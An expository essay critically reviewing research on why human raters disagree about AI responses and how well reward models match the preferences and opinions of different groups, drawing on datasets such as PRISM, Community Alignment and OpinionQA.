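An underspecified request has more than one sensible reading. When asked to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as robust and scalable, while another displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. A rater who wanted a working imitation would pick the second response. This is the simplest kind of multiple-answer prompt, because the responses follow different readings of the request and the user didn't say which one they meant.

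A request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" is most similar to the two metaphors. Both responses are nonsense verse about beans, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to taste.

Length and format don't fit neatly into Padmakumar and colleagues' grid of distinguishable and indistinguishable responses. Two responses can give the same advice at very different lengths, and raters can easily tell them apart and care which one they get. Raters can therefore disagree about which response is better even when the question has one correct answer.

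The refusal figures depend heavily on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection that Anthropic made to provoke harmful responses, while over 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Raters would disagree about refusals more often in a dataset with more prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

These frequencies all rest on small samples. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of them coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement. With 100 pairs, an observed 24 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 16 to 33 percent, so the apparent difference in errors between the datasets could be due to chance. The coders also sometimes disagreed with each other, with a kappa just under 0.6 when they had to name exactly the same set of causes.

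The coding also lacks a comparison group. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, even when all raters agree on the winner. To show that verbosity causes disagreement, someone would also have to code a sample of unanimous pairs and find fewer length differences there.

### Taste or error

Many developers of training methods treat disagreement as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and infers a hidden correct label from their votes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 38.97 percent of the 321,600 pairs in HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, as noisy. HH-RLHF has only one rater per prompt (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), so a flagged label can't be checked against another rater's and could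 be either a mistake or a sincere minority choice. *Optimal Transport* also observes that disagreement rises when prompts are complex or ambiguous, which is what differences in taste would produce.

Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that most disagreement reflects "individual predilections rather than annotator errors", with verbosity, complexity, an underspecified prompt or similar factors influencing over 75 percent of cases. They also found that reward models score pairs that raters disagree on about as decisively as pairs they agree on, which would be reasonable only if the dissenting votes were mistakes.

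The coding shows only that in most diverging pairs a reader can find a sensible reason for preferring either response. The coders worked from the texts, not from the raters' explanations, so they couldn't tell whether the raters acted on those reasons. They also had no category for raters who skimmed, misread the task or clicked the wrong button. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, such as offering the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers, to someone who wanted an algorithm for a different problem in number theory.

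The 14 and 24 percent therefore don't measure how much disagreement is noise. Some raters may have missed the mistake, which is noise, but others may have seen it and thought it mattered less than the rest of the response. And a careless choice between a long and a short response, which is also noise, would be recorded as a disagreement about verbosity.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) describes another hand-coding exercise, this time with a category for human mistakes. Some coders noted explicit errors in the original label, and others left no comment, usually because the mistake was obvious. Subjective or underspecified prompts and differing criteria were separate sources of unreliable feedback, so not all the disagreement in the data came from mistakes.

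Repeated judgements by the same rater would help to separate them. Suppose a rater picks the river with probability p each time, and p differs from rater to rater with an average of m. If repeated judgements are independent, then

- the same rater, asked twice, agrees with themselves with probability W, the average of p² + (1 − p)² over raters;
- two different raters agree with probability B = m² + (1 − m)²;
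- W − B equals twice the variance of p across raters.

If W and B are equal, raters don't differ in their tastes at all, however often they disagree. The wider the gap, the more of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Two populations with the same 60 percent preference share show the extremes:

| Population | Same rater agrees with themselves | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
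| 60% always pick the river, 40% always pick the weaver | 100% | 52% |
| Everyone picks the river six times in ten | 52% | 52% |

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can fill only the right-hand column, because different people judged each pair. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fills only the left-hand column, because the responses drew on each participant's personal memories and other people's choices between them would mean little. Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59 percent) when they had called it "slightly better".

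If raters in general are this changeable, two people with identical tastes would often disagree, and that inconsistency alone would explain a fair number of Zhang and colleagues' diverging pairs. A pair can count as diverging when it has one clear preference and one slight preference the other way, and the slight one might well flip on another day. The 11 and 15 percent of pairs with clear preferences on both sides are safer evidence of real differences, though raters failed to repeat even clear preferences about a quarter of the time.

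How often raters disagree also depends on the rating task. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs covering subjects including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics, and allowed ties. The groups gave the same verdict 70 percent of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5 percent of the time. In the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. Without the option of a tie, the groups would presumably have given opposite verdicts on some of these pairs.

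### PRISM: who the raters were and how they differed

Stable differences in taste may also depend on who the rater is. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations, two on anything they liked, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines about what made a response good. The sample includes census-matched groups for the United Kingdom and the United States, but all participants spoke English, and overall they were disproportionately white, Western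 and educated.

In a survey before the conversations, people largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models changed with the group. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B dropped seven places among participants in Asia and Mistral-7B rose seven among those in Africa. The ranking also changed with the topic, and one model that did well on controversial subjects did poorly in the free conversations. Some of this variation must be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people reshuffled the top ten considerably. And because participants wrote their own prompts, a group could favour a model simply because its members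 asked about things the model was good at.

Ratings might differ because people asked about different topics, so Kirk and colleagues looked for clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed within such clusters, so topic alone is unlikely to explain the differences, though the clusters are small.

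No model satisfied a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of coming first when shown with three others, compared with 25 percent for a random pick. The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the population was apparently slightly better off on average than with a representative panel of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

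Some PRISM participants rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses these repeats to argue that much of the apparent diversity in preferences may not be preference at all. It identifies 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. It attributes 57 percent of these to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. One participant, for example, scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper attributes another 32 percent to preferences that people seemed to construct on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

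These percentages describe only the cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57 percent of PRISM ratings are empty. The slider may also exaggerate the inconsistency. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it adds noise within each person's ratings, and a participant who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still rank it above the same alternative both times. The finding is a good reason to collect repeat ratings, but it doesn't reliably show how often pairwise choices would change.

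PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts, because consistent raters tended to see more harm. The authors interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased as well as random. The pattern may also arise partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, the filter would remove lenient raters along with unreliable ones.

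Raters who are perfectly consistent can still disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The authors point out that this calls for a better questionnaire, whereas genuine differences in values may call for a model that adapts to its users. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a reward model unrelated to the dataset of the same name, similarly distinguish valid differences in priorities from low-confidence judgements that come from ambiguity or lack of expertise.

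Some disagreement reflects stable differences between people, and some comes from judgements that the same person would reverse a week later. Present evidence doesn't settle the dispute over which accounts for most of it. Measuring the proportions would take a dataset in which many people judge the same pairs and then judge them again.

### When the responses are too alike

Raters can also agree because the replies they compare don't differ in ways that would divide them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (a different Zhang, with a team mostly at Meta) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, a rater who wanted a religious one still has to choose between two secular ones, and the label will reflect some minor difference in wording.

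To see how often this happens, the team surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. One was a standard response from Meta's Llama model. Of the other three, which the researchers prepared, two took opposite sides on a question of values and one stood in between. Most prompts tested two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and an emphasis on security versus self-expression.

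In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both dimensions, but the responses of 21 language models were not. In English, nearly all the models' responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a region that held only 41 percent of the human preference scores. The survey probably overstates how much values matter in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the options to differ on values and excluded choices of the standard Llama response from their main analysis. This does little to weaken the finding about the models, which answered the same prompts freely.

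Drawing more responses at random doesn't reliably produce a range of values. Only 15 percent of sets of four ordinary responses from one model included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

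They then tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. They built three training sets from PRISM's prompts, with candidates from one model, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from one model told to write diverse responses. A GPT-4o judge picked whichever response better matched a given value, and they trained models on its choices. Models fine-tuned on the first two sets beat their originals on that value only about half the time, while those trained on the third won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. So although PRISM's participants were varied, its 21 models didn't give them enough to choose between. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results. That is fair for comparing the three sets, but it doesn't show that people would notice the change.

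The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, which it released in 2025. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters from the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters explained their choice in their own words for 44 percent of the comparisons, whereas Zhang and colleagues' coders had no such explanations to work from. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough for a rough estimate of a preference share. With ten raters and a true share of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15.

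Community Alignment's responses were written to represent different values, so they should divide people more than those a chatbot normally produces. Its rate of disagreement therefore can't be taken as the rate in everyday use. Ordinary samples, however, can hide preferences for kinds of responses the model didn't produce.

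## The 150-pair test of a reward model against estimated user preferences

Few datasets hold enough judgements of the same pair to measure a preference share directly. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore asked three people to guess the share for 150 pairs, then compared the guesses with a reward model's predictions.

The reward model is a version of DeBERTa-V3 from the Open Assistant project. DeBERTa-V3 is a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots. This reward model was chosen because its training data are public and it was the most downloaded reward model on the hosting site Hugging Face at the time.

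The test used 25 pairs drawn at random from each of six datasets. Four of these had supplied the model's training data: WebGPT (answers to questions), HH-RLHF, OpenAI's collection of summaries, and a synthetic set, which the paper calls InstructGPT-J. The other two, PRISM and UltraFeedback, were out-of-domain, meaning the reward model was not trained on data from them. The paper doesn't state whether the in-domain pairs were held out from training. If some were not, the model had already seen their labels.

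### The ten-people question

The three annotators first categorized each pair by majority vote. They judged that 106 prompts had several correct answers and 44 had one. They also judged that the two responses were paraphrases in 26 pairs and clearly different in 124.

They then estimated how many out of ten different people would prefer answer A and how many would prefer answer B. Suppose their estimates for how many would prefer the river metaphor to the weaver are 7, 6 and 5. The average is 6, so the estimated preference share is 0.60. If the reward model scores the river 2.2 points above the weaver, the Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap to a probability of 0.90, and the prediction is off by 0.30.

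The average of these absolute differences is the L1 error. Padmakumar and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the predictions and the estimates follow a straight line. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose predictions are all twice as far from 0.5 as the estimates can still have a correlation of 1, though its L1 error would be above zero.

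### Results by type of pair

The intervals in this table come from Fisher's method, not from the paper. The method converts a correlation r to z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n pairs, and converts the two ends back to correlations.

| Pairs | Number | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval | L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-answer prompts | 106 | 0.572 | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.263 |
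| Single-answer prompts | 44 | 0.802 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.163 |
| In-domain | 100 | 0.734 | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.218 |
| Out-of-domain | 50 | 0.377 | 0.11 to 0.59 | 0.265 |
| Out-of-domain, multiple-answer | 34 | 0.251 | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.281 |
| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.52 to 0.73 | 0.244 |
| Indistinguishable responses | 26 | 0.631 | 0.32 to 0.82 | 0.176 |

The reward model did worse on multiple-answer prompts by both measures. The two intervals overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference between 0.572 and 0.802 gives a p-value of about 0.014, so the gap is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. The evidence is weaker when the pairs are divided further. Among in-domain pairs alone, the correlations are 0.691 and 0.835, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

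The lowest correlation, 0.251, is among the least certain. Its interval includes zero, which would mean no linear relationship, and extends almost to the correlation for multiple-answer prompts in general.

The count of 34 is probably a mistake too. Padmakumar and colleagues list 66 multiple-answer and 40 single-answer pairs in-domain, and 34 and 10 out-of-domain, which makes 106 in-domain pairs when there should be 100. Swapping the 40 and the 34 corrects every total and reproduces the published L1 errors for the larger groups to three decimal places. With 40 pairs, the interval would be −0.07 to 0.52, which makes no substantive difference.

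### Paraphrases

In their abstract, Padmakumar and colleagues name two kinds of difficult pair, those with multiple-answer prompts and those whose responses are paraphrases, and write that "reward models correlate weakly with user preferences in these cases." They make the same claim in the abstract they supplied for the NeurIPS conference. Their results don't support the claim about paraphrases. The correlations for indistinguishable and distinguishable responses are practically equal, at 0.631 and 0.640, and the L1 error is clearly lower for the indistinguishable ones, at 0.176 against 0.244. In the body of the paper, they concede that the model does about as well on paraphrases, or slightly better, but they repeat the stronger claim in the conclusion.

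We might expect a reward model to handle paraphrases well because two sentences with nearly the same content should produce similar internal states and therefore similar scores. The predicted probability that one is preferred would then be near 0.5. If people have little reason to prefer either sentence, their choices will also split about evenly. The hard label on such a pair may be close to random, but a model that can't distinguish the responses can't learn from that label that one is much better.

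The test had 26 paraphrased pairs, so it could have missed a real difference in either direction. Not all the pairs were as close as "fall" and "autumn", because annotators were supposed to mark responses as indistinguishable if they had essentially the same content with minor variations in style, and people can have strong preferences about style. The result is best read as an absence of evidence for the claim about paraphrases. The claim about multiple-answer prompts has better support.

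### Results by dataset

The drop from 0.734 in-domain to 0.377 out-of-domain suggests that the reward model did poorly on unfamiliar data, but the figures for individual datasets make this less clear. The last column gives the share of hard labels that the reward model predicted correctly on data held out of its training, according to OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the description published with the model. Padmakumar and colleagues don't name the exact version they used, so the column is for deberta-v3-large-v2, whose description fits best.

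| Dataset | Used in training | Correlation | L1 error | Accuracy on hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Yes | 0.974 | 0.114 | 69.3% |
| WebGPT | Yes | 0.677 | 0.171 | 61.6% |
| InstructGPT-J | Yes | 0.573 | 0.315 | 99.9% |
| OpenAI summaries | Yes | 0.468 | 0.274 | 71.5% |
| PRISM | No | 0.472 | 0.275 | – |
| UltraFeedback | No | 0.248 | 0.255 | – |

The L1 error is largest on a dataset the model was trained on, and the results for PRISM are almost identical to those for the summaries. Much of the in-domain advantage comes from HH-RLHF. Without it, the average in-domain L1 error is 0.253, barely below the 0.265 for out-of-domain pairs.

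A correlation of 0.974 is hard to believe. A model could reach it only if the average of three people's guesses had almost no random error, and on this dataset the model matches the recorded label only about 69 percent of the time. The 25 pairs may have happened to include many in which one response was plainly bad. The in-domain average depends heavily on this correlation.

InstructGPT-J is the opposite case, with nearly perfect accuracy and the worst L1 error of the six. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern identifies the winning response in this dataset. A model that learns this pattern can give almost every winner a probability near 1. If the annotators estimated that seven people in ten would prefer the winner, the prediction would be off by about 0.3 even though the model picked the right response. The DeBERTa-V3 versions that OpenAssistant lists all exceed 99.8 percent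 accuracy on this dataset, so the contrast doesn't depend on which one Padmakumar and colleagues used.

### Why correlation exaggerates the problem

Part of the fall in correlation on multiple-answer prompts may be due to range restriction rather than worse predictions. Range restriction means that the correlation between two quantities tends to fall when one of them varies less.

On single-answer prompts, many pairs set a right answer against a wrong one, so the preference shares should lie near 0 or 1. On multiple-answer prompts, more of them should lie near the middle. Let s be the standard deviation of the true shares and e the standard deviation of the model's errors. If the errors are unrelated to the shares, then

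correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

If e stays at 0.15, the correlation is 0.89 when s is 0.30 and 0.55 when s is 0.10. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors are larger relative to the real variation when s is smaller. This hypothetical drop is bigger than the published one, from 0.802 to 0.572, so range restriction alone could produce a gap of that size.

A narrower spread of shares would not raise the L1 error, though. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, e, of 0.15, the average absolute error is 0.12 whatever the spread of the shares. The published L1 error rises from 0.163 on single-answer prompts to 0.263 on multiple-answer ones, so the predictions were further from the estimates on multiple-answer prompts, and the spread of the shares does not fully explain the lower correlation.

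Overconfidence would explain the pattern. If a model gave the favoured response a probability of 0.90 in every pair, its error would be 0.05 where 95 percent of people agreed with it and 0.30 where only 60 percent did. The error would therefore be small on questions with one right answer and much larger on matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score contested pairs about as decisively as pairs people agree on, which fits this account.

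The trained model's L1 error of 0.263 can be compared with that of a model that ignores the responses and always predicts 0.50. If the estimated shares on multiple-answer prompts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the constant prediction would have an error of 0.25, slightly lower than the trained model's. If the shares clustered around the middle, its error would be much lower. Padmakumar and colleagues report neither the spread of the shares nor the error of a constant prediction, so the comparison can't be completed. The trained model's predictions do carry information that a constant lacks, since they correlate with the estimates at 0.572. The model probably often favors the same response as the estimated majority, but too strongly.

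That fault might be easy to reduce. Dividing every reward by the same number above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 0.5 without changing which response ranks first. This would shrink the errors on evenly divided pairs but enlarge them on nearly unanimous ones. Padmakumar and colleagues did not test it.

Another weakness of correlation here is that it depends on which response in a pair is called A. Suppose two invented pairs have true shares of 0.9 and 0.6 for A and predictions of 0.8 and 0.9. The prediction rises as the share falls, so the correlation is −1. Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its share to 0.4 and its prediction to 0.1, which changes the correlation to +1. The responses, people and model are the same as before, and the errors are still 0.1 and 0.3.

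Randomly shuffling the order of the responses largely removes the problem in a large sample. If a dataset always lists the winning response first and nobody shuffles it, the shares bunch above 0.5, which weakens the correlation. Padmakumar and colleagues don't describe how they ordered the responses, which is another reason to trust the L1 errors more than the correlations, especially for sets of 25 pairs.

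### How well three people can guess for ten

All of these figures treat the annotators' guesses as the preferences of users. Guesses have a clear advantage over asking the same three people for their own preferences. Three votes can only produce a share of 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If the true share is 0.60, a share calculated from the votes of three randomly chosen people is off by 0.23 on average, about as much as the reward model's own errors. An annotator who prefers the weaver but knows that most people like rivers can also use that knowledge in a guess, but not in a vote.

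Padmakumar and colleagues write that empirical evidence favours their question over direct votes, but they cite none. They also don't report how closely the three annotators agreed, which would at least have indicated how much random error the averages contain.

Random error in the guesses would lower the correlation most on multiple-answer prompts, again because of range restriction. Suppose the averaged guesses miss the true shares by a standard deviation of 0.11 on both kinds of prompt, and the true shares have the same spreads as before, 0.30 and 0.10. A reward model with a correlation of 0.85 with the true shares on both kinds would then appear to have correlations of 0.80 and 0.57, almost exactly the published figures. Guessing errors of that size would affect the L1 result less, accounting for less than 0.02 of the 0.263 if they are independent of the model's errors.

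Errors that all three annotators share are harder to deal with, since averaging doesn't remove them. The closest evidence comes from *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019), in which 1,960 crowdworkers labeled the emotion in photographs of ambiguous faces on a scale from negative to positive. The study compared eight ways of estimating how a large group would distribute its answers. Workers gave either their own view or a guess at other people's, by picking one label, picking every plausible label, ranking the plausible labels, or dividing 100 tokens among the labels.

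Asking workers to guess other people's choices helped in one format, in which they ticked every label they thought others would pick. This format needed 40 percent fewer workers and 21.4 percent less worker time to match the accuracy of the ordinary method, in which each worker picks the single best label. In the other formats, asking workers to guess other people's choices was no more effective than asking for their own view. Workers who divided tokens among the labels took longer and tended to put too many tokens on too few labels.

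The ten-people question resembles the token format because annotators divide ten people between two responses. If they make the same mistake there, they will answer "nine out of ten" when the true number is seven. The estimated shares would then be too extreme, and an overconfident reward model would look more accurate than it is. For example, a prediction of 0.90 would match the estimated share but be 0.20 above the true one.

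This is only a hint about the direction of the bias. Faces have more than two possible labels, and Chung and colleagues say that their findings apply best where answers vary because the material is ambiguous. People may understand both metaphors and still prefer different ones. Annotators guessing about taste may also assume that other people are like themselves, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

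The question doesn't specify who the ten people are. An annotator in New York and another in Delhi could picture different groups, and each could answer correctly for the one they pictured. Research on offensive speech, where judging on behalf of others is called vicarious annotation, gives some reason for concern. When American annotators predicted what people of other political leanings would find offensive, their accuracy depended on their own politics, and Republicans' reactions were the hardest to predict. Three annotators are too few to cover such differences, so the reward model's score on this test partly reflects whom they imagined.

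The printed form also has an error in the last of its eleven options. The options should run from ten people for A to ten people for B, but the last repeats the first, "10 A 0 B." This may just be a typing error in the appendix, since the paper describes the scale correctly elsewhere. If the annotators saw the form as printed, they had no proper way to record unanimous support for B.

A five-to-five answer to the ten-people question can also hide indifference, as an evenly split vote can. This is easiest to imagine when the two responses are paraphrases of each other. The question assumes that people have preferences to report, and *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that researchers should check this assumption before they combine any answers.

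Annotators also estimated user preferences after deciding whether the prompt had one correct answer or several. Someone who has just ticked "multiple possible correct answers" may lean towards an even split for that reason alone. This would pull the estimates for those prompts towards 0.5 and inflate the error of any model that makes confident predictions on them.

Checking the annotators' guesses against real votes would settle most of these doubts. A researcher could take the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged, ask three new annotators the ten-people question about them, and measure how far their answers fall from the recorded votes. Over many pairs, this would show whether annotators make the shares too extreme. Until someone does this, the same uncertainty applies to the retrained model's score, because Padmakumar and colleagues used the same 150 estimates to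 evaluate it.

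## Survey comparisons: which groups' opinions reward models match

Opinion polls record people's answers and which groups they belong to, so researchers don't have to guess what each group thinks. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used polls to build OpinionQA, a dataset for studying language models. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Elle (2025) adapted the method to reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using 493 of the OpinionQA questions.

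### From rewards to survey answers

The method has four steps:

- Attach each answer option to the question in turn and score it with the reward model, leaving out any option to refuse.
- Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, P(option) = e^r(option) / Σ e^r, where the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.
- Measure the distance between these probabilities and the fractions of a group that chose each option.
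- Divide by the largest possible distance, subtract the result from 1, and average over all questions. The outcome is the alignment score, and 1 is a perfect match.

When the options have a natural order, Elle uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and by how many steps. Otherwise, Elle uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't account for the number of steps.

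In an invented example, a survey asks "How worried are you about crime?" and offers the options "very", "somewhat" and "not at all". The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, which a softmax converts to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In group X, 90 percent of people answered "very", 10 percent "somewhat" and nobody "not at all". To match them, 0.23 of the probability has to move from "somewhat" to "very" and 0.09 from "not at all" to "somewhat", a total distance of 0.32. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.32/2 = 0.84. Group Y is more divided, with a split of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and its alignment is 0.76, so the model appears to be closer to group X.

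### What the seven reward models matched

Elle tested seven open reward models, mostly from 2023, and also compared them with the participants in the PRISM dataset.

| Reward model | Alignment with all PRISM respondents |
|---|---|
| Pythia7B | 0.930 |
| Starling | 0.893 |
| UltraRM | 0.887 |
| DeBERTa (base version) | 0.853 |
| Pythia1B | 0.833 |
| LLMBlender | 0.809 |
| Beaver | 0.732 |

The score depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group, but it's hard to say what a high score means. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so most prompts have only one respondent. If each human distribution were just that person's choice, a model would have to predict almost every choice with near certainty to reach 0.930, which is not believable. The human distributions must have been flatter than that, and Elle doesn't explain how they were constructed.

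On OpinionQA, the models' overall scores differed, but the groups ranked in a similar order by how closely each model matched their opinions. Rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Elle reports that the models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with very strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low.

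Agreement between the models varied a lot from one attribute to another:

| Attribute | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Sex | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Region and education are both in the lower half, so the finding about less-educated Southerners is weaker than the one about income. It also seems to combine two separate results, since each of OpinionQA's groups is defined by a single attribute.

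The lowest figure, 0.05 for citizenship, is less striking than it looks because citizenship has only two groups, so any two models have a correlation of either 1 or −1. The average is 0.05 when five models are closer to one group and two to the other. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 45 percent of the time. The 0.43 for sex corresponds to a 6–1 split. Three of the seven models also come from one project, OpenAssistant, so they are not seven independent data points.

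Elle then tried to steer the scores towards particular groups by adding text before the question. One version was a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third gave the person's answer to an earlier survey question. None reliably improved the match with the target group, and most models did better without the added text. Elle writes that steering had almost no statistically significant effects but also reports p-values below 0.001 for all three methods. The effect sizes, between 0.064 and 0.148, suggest the text did change the alignment scores, but only slightly. One possible reason is that a self-description raises or lowers the rewards of all the options together, and the softmax cancels any shared change.

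### The scale of the rewards

Elle sets aside the differences in overall alignment because, in Elle's view, preference training depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. That isn't quite right, since the odds rule given earlier makes the language model's output depend on the size of the reward gap as well. A more serious problem is that the order of the groups can also change with the scale of the rewards. Dividing the three rewards in the example by four reverses the result:

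| Rewards | Model's distribution | Alignment with group X | Alignment with group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.42 / 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

A developer who also divided β by four would get the same language model at the optimum. The survey method would still match the first set of rewards to group X and the second to group Y.

Small reward gaps between answer options produce flat distributions, which look most like groups whose members are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in language models when they put 25 questions from a large US census survey to 43 models. The order and lettering of the options strongly affected the answers. When averaged over different orders, the answers of models without instruction tuning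 were close to uniform whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to uniform than to the census answers. Each model therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

The pattern also held on the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA. Low-income people gave the most nearly uniform answers among income groups, as did moderates among ideological groups. Elle's reward models also ranked low-income people high and the ideological extremes low. If all seven models gave fairly flat distributions, they would rank the groups similarly without having learned anyone's opinions. This is a conjecture, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test reward models. One could easily check it by giving every option the same probability, computing the alignment with each group, and seeing whether the groups fall in the same order. Elle doesn't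 report this comparison.

### Survey options are not chat responses

A reward model learns from whole replies to users, but OpinionQA tests it on fragments such as "A very good thing". Another of Elle's tests casts doubt on how well some of the models handle short texts. It uses StereoSet, a collection of sentences for measuring stereotypes, which gives three continuations of each context, one of them irrelevant. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, the irrelevant one is about a dog that wants a walk. Beaver, DeBERTa and Pythia1B showed no clear preference among the three kinds of continuation. If a model can't reliably score a sensible sentence above an irrelevant one, its scores for survey answers are weak evidence of an opinion.

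Elle found no significant effect of question format on the ranking of the options, but tested only one question, about whether robots or computers will take over the respondent's work. Santurkar and colleagues had already left open whether opinions measured by multiple choice carry over to ordinary conversation.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) got a different result with a different kind of test. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They scored the statements with three open reward models, including UltraRM, which Elle also tested. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This lean was strong on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored higher.

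This result doesn't necessarily contradict Elle's. Comparing the average scores of left and right statements shows which side the model favours, even if all the rewards are shrunk. The survey method's result also depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across the options, so a model could favour the left-leaning option on most questions and still come out closest to a divided group with no particular lean. However, GPT-3.5 may have written one side of the statement pairs more persuasively than the other, which could skew the comparison of average scores.

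### Raters and the instructions they follow

Santurkar and colleagues offer the best-known evidence that raters shape the opinions a model expresses. Language models without feedback training expressed opinions closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closer to the opinions of people who were liberal, well educated and well off. This roughly matched OpenAI's description of the raters for InstructGPT, an early feedback-tuned model. Those raters were mostly young and often had college degrees. Almost none were 65 or older, an age group whose opinions all the models matched poorly.

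But the differences between groups are small. For text-davinci-003, a feedback-tuned model, alignment was 0.708 with people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 with those earning under $30,000. For ada, a model without feedback training, the figures were 0.807 and 0.833. Santurkar and colleagues warn that their method can't identify the raters, because OpenAI did not disclose the data or workforce behind its production models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups could come from the models' sensitivity to the order and lettering of the answer options.

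A political lean can also appear without any rater expressing a political preference. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They first removed the little political content they could find. The resulting models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. A simple word-pattern model trained on the same facts showed a similar lean for only one dataset, so differences in style probably don't explain most of the lean. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention that the model may have picked up political associations in pretraining, when a language model learns from vast amounts of text before anyone rates its output.

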